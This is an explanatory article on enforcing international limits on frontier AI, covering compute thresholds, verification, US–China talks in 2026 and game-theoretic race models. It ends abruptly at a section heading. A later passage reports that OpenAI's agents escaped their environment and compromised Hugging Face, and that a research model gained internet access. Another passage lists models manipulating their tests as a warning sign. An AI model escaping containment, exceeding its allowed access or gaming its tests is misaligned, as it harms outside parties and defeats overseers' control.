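# Can global rules on frontier AI be enforced? Evidence from verification research and from the steel, nuclear and solar trades

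## What would global rules on frontier AI cover, and what does enforcing them mean?

Global rules on frontier AI are proposed international agreements that would limit or supervise the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. "Frontier AI" means whichever systems are most capable at a given time, and the work of building them. Many of the proposals come from researchers and campaigners who fear that companies will create a superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to control it. As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on frontier AI development exists. If governments signed one, they would need a way to find out whether the others were complying (verification) and a way to make a breach impossible or unattractive (enforcement).

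### How companies build frontier AI, and why most proposals count compute

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it answers a question. Training sets these weights. The developer has the model predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data, and after each batch of predictions adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The model produces gibberish at first, but after trillions of words it can write an essay or a computer program. In a shorter stage called post-training, the developer adjusts the model to follow instructions or work through long problems. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference.

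A FLOP (short for floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic operation, and developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP it uses. These totals are so large that developers write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10²⁵ is ten times as large. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which relates to total FLOP as speed relates to distance. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI.

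Ordinary processors are far too slow for this work, so developers buy AI chips, which are specialised for training and running large models. The American company Nvidia released one such chip, the H100, in 2022. It is no longer the fastest, but analysts still measure mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents. Chips have to exchange results constantly during a large run, so developers wire thousands of them together in data centres, large buildings with heavy-duty power supplies and cooling.

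*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, gives a way to convert FLOP into a number of chips. It estimates that sixteen H100s need about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP. A week has about 600,000 seconds, so each chip would have to perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is close to the H100's top rated speed for 16-bit numbers. Real training runs often reach half that speed or less, so chip counts based on this estimate are too low, perhaps by a factor of two or three.

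Compute is easier to regulate than the data and good algorithms a developer also needs. An engineer can carry an algorithm across a border in her head, but chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and only a few companies can make the best ones. The MIRI draft sets its limits in operations largely because they are relatively easy to define and measure. It acknowledges that limiting what a trained system can do would be preferable. But nobody can test a system before it exists, and by then the developer already has what the rule was meant to prevent.

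Compute is only a stand-in for capability, though. As developers find better methods, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model, so a ceiling that looked strict becomes lax after a few years. MIRI therefore proposes restricting research into better algorithms as well, but that rule is much harder to write.

### The four steps of enforcement

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls. Enforcement starts with a clear rule, such as a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. If a country's rivals suspect it of a run three times that size, somebody has to establish whether the run took place, somebody has to judge whether it broke the rule, and somebody has to respond if it did.

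The treaty's wording may cause problems before any inspection begins. Suppose the country carried out ten training runs of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, each starting from the previous run's weights. The treaty would need to specify whether these count as ten legal runs or one illegal run. It would also need to specify whether the total includes post-training and the compute an older model used to generate training data for the new one. If the treaty leaves these questions open, a country accused of a violation can argue that the rules allowed what it did.

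Somebody then has to detect the violation. A large run leaves traces in chip purchases, in electricity use and in the memories of the people who worked on it, but none of these measures total FLOP. The suspected government will also offer an innocent explanation, for instance that the chips were running inference for paying customers. An international body, or each member government for itself, must then decide whether the evidence proves a violation, and the most convincing evidence may come from a spy whom the accuser cannot risk exposing. Even after a clear verdict, the other members still have to act, which usually hurts them too, because a country that cuts off trade also loses that trade.

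A government considering defection (breaking the agreement while others keep it) can estimate its chance of being punished by multiplying the probabilities along this chain. Suppose, using invented figures, that it sees a 70% chance of detection, a 70% chance that the others then agree on a verdict, and a 70% chance that they then act on it. The overall chance of punishment is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about one in three. Perfect detection would raise it only to 49%, because the others might still fail to agree or act.

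Denying inputs works differently, because a country that cannot get enough AI chips cannot carry out the forbidden run, regardless of how others would have responded to it. Suppliers still have to track where the chips go, and denial does not constrain a country that can make its own.

Most of the technical literature deals with detection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, ask only whether a mechanism is technically feasible and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. This is a sensible way to divide up the work, but a mechanism can pass their test and still be one that no government would accept.

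### Treaties, pledges, national laws and export controls

"Global rules" can mean several quite different legal arrangements, and the four steps look different in each of them.

A binding treaty creates obligations under international law. Governments sign it, their parliaments usually have to approve it, and it can set up a permanent body with inspectors. AI proposals most often copy treaties of this type. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It also cites the support of António Guterres, then the United Nations Secretary-General, for an AI organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A treaty about AI need not limit frontier development. The Council of Europe's framework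 convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no ceiling on training.

Leaders can also make a political pledge, in a joint statement or in separate remarks after a meeting. This takes days, while a treaty takes years. But a pledge creates no legal duty, and a country that breaks one loses only reputation and goodwill. Pledges also tend to be vague, which makes a breach hard to prove.

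Under parallel national laws, each country regulates the companies on its own soil, ideally with rules that match. The response step is strong because a state has courts, police and fines. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a compute threshold without imposing a ban. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. But no government has a right to inspect how well a rival applies its own law, and any government can repeal its law or quietly stop applying it. These laws also do not necessarily bind a state's own military laboratories, which may be the developers that matter in a race between great powers.

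Export controls need no agreement between countries. A government forbids its companies to sell certain goods abroad or makes them apply for a licence. The target country has promised nothing, so if it gets the goods anyway, the lawbreakers are the sellers and smugglers. The main difference from a mutual limit is that an export control slows down a rival but not the country that imposes it.

### What the proposals would limit

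The MIRI draft sets several thresholds and gives reasons for them. It would ban training above its Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a little below the compute used to train good models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the draft's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the threshold by the middle of that year.

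An agreement could not undo those runs. Developers have published the weights of many of the models, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. MIRI thinks an agreement could still prevent large modifications to the old models, so the draft also bans post-training them above 10²³ FLOP. The Monitored Threshold is lower, at 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in a week. Training between that level and the ban stays legal under supervision. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how inspectors might check compliance with such agreements, describes a review in which developers hand over all the code for a run and inspectors look for important new AI methods.

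Other proposals set the limit much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the training limits from MIRI's draft and from proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The last two columns of the table below convert each limit using two figures given above, DeepSeek-V3's training compute and the yardstick of sixteen H100s running for a week.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Compared with DeepSeek-V3 | H100s that reach the limit in 16 weeks |
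|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | one third | 100 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 times | 1,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 330 times | 100,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 330 times | 100,000 |

The loosest limit is a thousand times the strictest, so the two set inspectors very different tasks. At eight chips to a server, a hundred H100s fill about thirteen servers, which would fit in a large room. Even if poor efficiency tripled that number, the installation would still be small. A hundred thousand H100s draw some 70 megawatts for the chips alone. The lower the limit, the smaller the secret facility needed to break it. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is far easier to police, but it lets developers train models with hundreds of times the compute of DeepSeek-V3. However well it could be checked, it would do little to reassure anyone who believes such models are already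 dangerous.

A compute threshold can also be set for speed, and Koopmanschap and Barten allow for both versions. Speed is easier to check, because a data centre's top speed follows from the number and type of its chips, whereas nobody can see from the outside how many operations it has performed. By the same measure, a site with 1,000 H100s reaches at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so it needs at least about 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, to get to 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors who know the chip count and visit more often than that have some assurance that the site has not reached the limit by itself between visits, though several sites could still reach it by pooling their work.

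The agreement must then list the chips it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten deal only with specialised AI chips and leave out ordinary processors and the graphics cards in gaming computers. They leave for further research whether somebody could break a limit with a warehouse full of gaming cards. This is a real concern for a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because so few H100s are needed to reach that threshold.

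Most drafts also need a rule about what registered chips may do, since nobody proposes to switch off all existing AI. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, the agreement MIRI drafted would let chips run existing models but forbid using the chips for large-scale training. Checks on how the chips are used would distinguish the two.

Limits on research are the most ambitious part of global rules and the least clear. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers training data. Better data can make a model more dangerous without any extra compute, so an agreement might want to restrict improvements in data, but it is unclear what counts as an improvement. The paper suggests substitutes that inspectors could at least define: a cap on the share of AI-generated text, a list of models that may generate it, or a list of subjects that the data may cover. Inspectors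 could then keep logs of the training data and check it with software that detects AI-written text. Each substitute restricts something measurable but misses other ways to improve data. For example, a carefully chosen set of human-written mathematics problems would pass a test for AI-generated text and might improve a model a good deal. Inspectors could also review only the training done on chips they monitor, so a state could still develop new algorithms in a secret data centre and train with them there.

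The first of the four steps requires a number that both sides can write down, and total compute comes closest to providing one. But total compute measures an input, and any figure based on it will go out of date. Nobody yet knows how to word the rules that would keep it useful for longer.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these drafts would require. The talks between the United States and China matter most, because their companies build nearly all frontier AI.

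The United States and China entered their AI talks as competitors. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a July conference in Shanghai. Chinese state media and commentators took Washington's wish for AI talks as a sign that it feared losing its lead. By September the two governments were holding an AI dialogue, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), which was published as President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit. In public, President Donald Trump played the subject down. In a 24 September post quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and that this was also China's position.

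The visit produced no formal AI agreement, but according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The published wording does not require either government to report anything through the channel. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, saw no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to keep problems from escalating. That assessment seems about right. When an AI system does something alarming, a hotline can help each side quickly find out whether the other intended it, but it sets no limits that could be enforced.

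Even the name of the subject differs between the two official texts. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not for the far-beyond-human system that MIRI wants to prevent. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text kept the old one. The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but a treaty would need both sides to agree on its central term.

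The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, Washington had announced tighter restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The American treasury secretary and secretary of state, whose departments had helped draft the restrictions, sat beside Trump at the talks (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026).

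Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed worldwide regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control. This was Xi's appeal, not a joint commitment. The only agreement Xinhua reports is that the two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", a phrase about the relationship in general.

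Some reports nevertheless had the leaders agreeing on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to Trump's interview with the American broadcaster NBC. His words were softer than the headline: "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." Asked what "minimum" meant, he said they had not gone into the definition. The phrase does not appear in the Chinese readout. BigGo Finance also reports that Trump said on the same day that he would not allow strong regulation that sought to control the technology. His remark to NBC does mark a change from September, when he expected no movement on guardrails. But "minimum guardrails" fails at the first step as an enforceable rule, because nobody could say what would breach it.

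One reported understanding is a little more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese readout of the meeting does not mention military AI. The understanding covers the use of AI, not its development, so an army could comply with it while its country trained models of any size. "Involved" might mean that an officer weighs each target, or that one presses a button when the software recommends it. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

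## Why would countries and companies race if all would rather slow down?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced their support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). None of their companies stopped building more capable models. They may have been insincere, but people who sincerely want a slowdown can also end up racing. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives several explanations of how this happens. Depending on which is right, a treaty might need inspectors and penalties, or little more than reassurance, or there might be nothing to negotiate.

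### Three games with the same two choices

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore races in either case. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July, reporting that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Signing a treaty does not by itself change the payoffs in the table. To work, the treaty has to make racing while the other side slows worth less than 3, which requires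 both detection and a penalty.

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. The numbers here match those in the first table, except that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a system built in a hurry may escape its makers' control.

| Stag hunt | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

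Now A wants to slow if B slows, and wants to race only if B races. If A puts the chance that B will slow at q, slowing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A should slow once q reaches one half. Neither side wants to cheat, but a government may still race if it fears the other will. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes the US–China problem in nearly these terms, saying that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A treaty for a stag hunt needs good inspections much more than it needs penalties.

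In deadlock, at least one side would rather have both race than both slow down. In the next table, A is that side, and B keeps its payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma.

| Deadlock | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 2, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 3, 1 |

Perfect inspections would not help here, because A does not want the bargain even if B keeps it. If both move from racing to restraint, B gains 2 points and A loses 1. B could therefore offer A a trade concession worth between 1 and 2 points, which would leave both better off, provided restraint can be exchanged for trade concessions. Otherwise, someone has to change A's mind about what the race is worth.

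The outcome therefore depends heavily on how likely the players think a disaster is, and how bad it would be. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma any race, whether one country runs it or both, ends in disaster with probability p. If a government considers disaster no worse than losing the race (0 points), racing alone is worth 5(1 − p), which is less than the 3 points it gets when both slow down only if p exceeds 40%. If it puts disaster at −10, the threshold is about 13%. Above these levels the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Two governments could agree on p and still be playing different games because one of them fears defeat more.

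### How long can cheating stay hidden?

Governments and companies choose repeatedly whether to race or hold back. A country that cheats this year may face a rival that races next year, and that prospect can keep both sides cooperating even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Call the payoffs T for cheating alone, R for joint restraint and P for joint racing. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one, so that at d = 0.9 a payoff one period away counts for 90% of the same payoff today. Suppose that cheating goes unseen for k periods, after which the other side races for good. Keeping the agreement is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A cheat collects T for k periods and P from then on, which adds up to

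T(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + dᵏP/(1 − d).

Restraint holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. At d = 0.9, the agreement survives a lag of six periods (0.9⁶ = 0.53) but not seven (0.48). If the prize for cheating rises to T = 9, the right-hand side becomes 6/8, or 0.75, and the agreement survives a lag of two periods (0.81) but not three (0.73).

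If a period is three months, the first agreement holds with up to a year and a half of undetected cheating, and the second with only half a year. Inspectors who are certain to find a secret project but take nine months would be fast enough for the first agreement but too slow for the second. Impatience also shortens the lag an agreement can withstand. A leader who expects to lose office soon may care less about later periods, and at d = 0.8 even the agreement with the smaller prize holds only with a lag of at most three periods.

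This argument holds only if the cheat is worse off once the other side finds out. Suppose that k periods of secret work produce a decisive and permanent lead, such as an insurmountable military advantage. However hard the rival then races, the cheat gets some winner's payoff W in every later period instead of P, so W replaces P in the formula. As W rises towards R, the right-hand side rises towards 1. Once W is as large as R, no value of d below 1 can satisfy the condition, so cheating pays off even for a country or company that cares a great deal about the future.

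The agreement can still work if countries detect a secret advance before it gives a decisive lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pact between the United States and China, finds that the pact holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. That time runs out faster when the two are closer in capability, while cheaper monitoring and a faster response both extend it. Nobody knows whether AI offers a decisive lead. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not turn this into lasting control over the Soviet Union. But the threat of retaliation stops reassuring a government once it believes that its rival might win permanently.

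### How competition eats into safety

Besides racing or slowing down, a developer can stay in the race and spend less on precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of that decision.

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by choosing a lower safety level when μ is small. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash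 equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team gains by changing only its own.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More rivals generally means more danger. When n teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. But more rivals can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and with more entrants the winner is less likely to be weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about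 1.3%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, supports the general rule, finding that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

In this model, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. When they all know every team's capability, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead of the second team and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Depending on the setting, this full knowledge can be more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability, or it can be safer, as can happen when enmity is low and μ is small.

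The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, cannot make agreements, and cannot respond to what they learn about each other's precautions, so the paper's result is not an argument against inspections. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more relevant to a treaty because its two firms can change speed at any moment, and the point of inspecting is to respond to what the inspectors find. Their result supports inspections. If firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time, slowing down becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

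The model also has a limit of safe capability, which rises steadily as safety research advances. When the more capable firm passes this limit, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the distance beyond it. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria, as in a stag hunt, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. Two evenly matched firms starting at the safe limit do better by keeping to it together once the effective yearly rate of disaster exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), where α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both race, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, the firms prefer racing together until the disaster rate reaches 5% a year. This threshold is high because the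 model assumes that disaster costs the firms only their own future profits, and firms that also cared about everyone else would slow down at a lower risk.

In the equilibrium with restraint, only the leader (or two tied firms) ever pauses. A firm that is behind always races until it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found something similar among people playing a simplified race. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. An experimental game differs greatly from a national AI programme, but both results suggest that a treaty will have most trouble with whoever is in second place, and a limit that freezes the current ranking gives the second-placed country little reason to sign.

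### Does the race defeat its own purpose?

Some critics think winning is worth less than it is in the models, because the winner may end up with a system that serves no government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who cannot accept lagging behind a rival may come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology. Racing would also make it much harder for competitors to cooperate on safety research, and would encourage secrecy, which would give the public less chance to debate the danger.

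An essay published by Lawfare argues that although winning the race might bring unassailable military dominance, coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. A country that expects to lose therefore has strong reasons to do something drastic first. This makes a peaceful victory less likely, because each step towards dominance makes an attack on the leader more tempting.

The opposing case starts from the consequences of losing the race. In *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, Anthropic called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, which could use powerful AI to repress citizens at unprecedented scale and change the balance of power among nations. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, this is a claim that e, the enmity between teams, is close to 1, meaning that a rival's victory would be almost as bad as an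 AI disaster.

The critics' argument lowers the value of T, the payoff from racing while the other side holds back. If both governments accepted it, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, which would be an improvement. But in a stag hunt the best reply to a racing rival is still to race, so a government could fully agree with the critics and keep racing until someone showed it that the other side had stopped. The two camps disagree partly about facts that nobody knows yet, above all how likely a system built in a hurry is to escape control.

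### What the companies did in 2026

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its central complaint, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but they did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague.

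The statement fits a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt equally well. In both, people who want a slowdown would first ask for ways to check on the others. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the companies would still race once they were sure that everyone else had slowed.

The three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives part of the answer. It calls for outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own and left the other two to joint action. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since evaluators reduce what a company can hide but do not by themselves slow it down. Amodei also wrote that some of the second step would be legally difficult without government support.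 Even willing rivals therefore cannot simply agree among themselves.

In November, Amodei (2026) then outlined American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and it would set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI. The last of its five principles is pacing the frontier. Amodei rejected a full stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also wants Washington to maintain export controls while it seeks coordination with China. So towards American competitors he sounds like a player in a stag hunt. With China, he wants restraint on both sides while America keeps its lead, and it would be harder to get Beijing to agree to that.

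David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who shaped the administration's hands-off approach to AI, questioned whether Anthropic needed anyone's cooperation. In September he replied that Anthropic was itself the frontier and should go ahead without pretending to need permission (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in October he objected to the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a safety bill he said Anthropic had written. He argued that this threshold, the same as in the EU's AI Act, would eventually cover much smaller startups. Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, also noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the man calling for a slowdown runs the company that is currently winning.

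Sacks's first objection has some theoretical support. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium with restraint, the leader pauses by itself once it is far enough past the safe limit. But it pauses only until its rival catches up, so a leader with competitors close behind would pause only briefly. His point about the threshold is also fair, because the number of developers above any fixed threshold will grow as compute becomes cheaper. That is a reason to update the threshold, but it doesn't weaken the case for having one.

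OpenAI did pause by itself, twice. In August its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development. Around the same time, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the second pause, which ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access.

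A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not make pauses like these. They make sense if the company expected to suffer much of the harm from another accident itself, since a lab whose agents attack outsiders risks losing customers and prompting regulators to intervene. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, between them. They show that a company can stop for days or weeks to repair its own containment. Nothing in 2026 tested whether one would give up a year for everybody's safety.

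### How much time does the American lead buy?

The Center for American Progress argued before the September summit that controlling AI requires time, and that economic and geopolitical pressure makes time scarce. If the United States were far enough ahead of China, it could slow down for some of that time without anyone else's agreement.

Estimates of the lead vary. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These comparisons leave out anything companies have built but not released. They also don't measure how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.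 The AI Futures Project puts that at about a year, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

The longer estimate is plausible if followers depend on the leader. Copying a known method is easier than finding a new one, so followers would have less to copy if the leader stopped. American officials already accuse Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. In *America First*, mtslive takes this reasoning further and asks whether the United States, as the only country able to produce a frontier model, could set the pace alone. On this account, the case for coordination rests on the premise that China would otherwise overtake the United States, but some people who worry about that also doubt the quality of Chinese progress.

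However, if a rival develops at the leader's old full speed, the leader can delay its own progress only by the length of its lead before the rival catches up. Suppose the lead is three months. If the leader slows to half speed, the rival catches up after six months, and the leader has delayed its progress by three. If the leader slows to a quarter of full speed, the rival catches up after four months, and the delay is again three. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research. A three-month lead falls far short of that, and even the AI Futures Project's estimate of the lead reaches only the lower end of that range.

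The year would also carry risk. The AI Futures Project suggests capping the existential risk that each frontier company may run, for example at 1% a month as judged by outside assessors. A company that stayed at the cap for twelve months would run a total risk of about 11%. The time gained by slowing down is worth having only if developers use it to reduce this risk.

### Why neither government will slow down alone

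Trump has said that regulating AI could let China eclipse the United States, and that the country that leads on the technology "wins". ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes his post from the week of Amodei's first essay: "We are leading China, and all others". Saunders reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium on the same grounds and said that companies were responsible for making their products safe. By the end of the month the White House had offered the companies terms that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Amodei's November proposals also met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

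A government in a prisoner's dilemma won't slow down alone for fear of being overtaken, but it would welcome a limit that bound both sides and that it could check. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that in early October Trump rejected calls for joint work with China and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. His position looks more like deadlock, in which a government prefers racing to a mutual limit because it expects to win. Yet he had agreed to a safety dialogue with Xi a week earlier and spoke of "minimum guardrails" in November, so his preferences may be less firm than his rhetoric suggests.

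Chinese officials object to the terms on which Americans propose to slow down, but they rarely argue that they must race. China's Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's first essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the plan a Cold War playbook, pointing to its provisions for containing China. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, similarly warned that safety talks could become another attempt to hold back China's technology. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, was friendlier and spoke of a growing need for cooperation.

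A ceiling on frontier AI combined with export controls on chips would keep China in second place for as long as both lasted, so Beijing might prefer a race it could still win to joint restraint on those terms. China's aims may also differ somewhat from those of the United States. ABC News describes American companies as chasing the frontier with advanced chips and huge data centres, while China seeks wide adoption of cheaper open models. A training limit would affect China little at first if it were set above the level of those models, but would undermine that strategy if it were set below.

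Wagman's proposal is meant to avoid a fight over rankings. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models becoming better at manipulating their tests, and on which development steps would slow or pause when those signs appeared. Both could keep competing while the risk seemed low, without a permanent speed limit, and would slow down when racing alone had become least attractive. The plan is weakest when the slowdown is due. One side will be ahead, and the other will have to believe that the leader has really stopped. Some of the warning signs would also appear first inside company laboratories, where a rival government cannot look.

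## Can large concentrations of AI chips be found and counted?

A rival government cannot look inside an AI company's laboratory, but it can photograph the company's data centres from orbit and may learn from chip makers how many chips they shipped. Inspectors enforcing an agreement to limit compute would need both kinds of information. They would have to follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and find the millions of chips that companies and governments already owned when the agreement began.

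In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) considers new chips much easier to track than existing ones. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if no new chip can reach an unmonitored owner, inspectors need to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start. That search would have to be thorough, because governments that expect a ban have a reason to stockpile chips beforehand.

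### Following new chips from the factory

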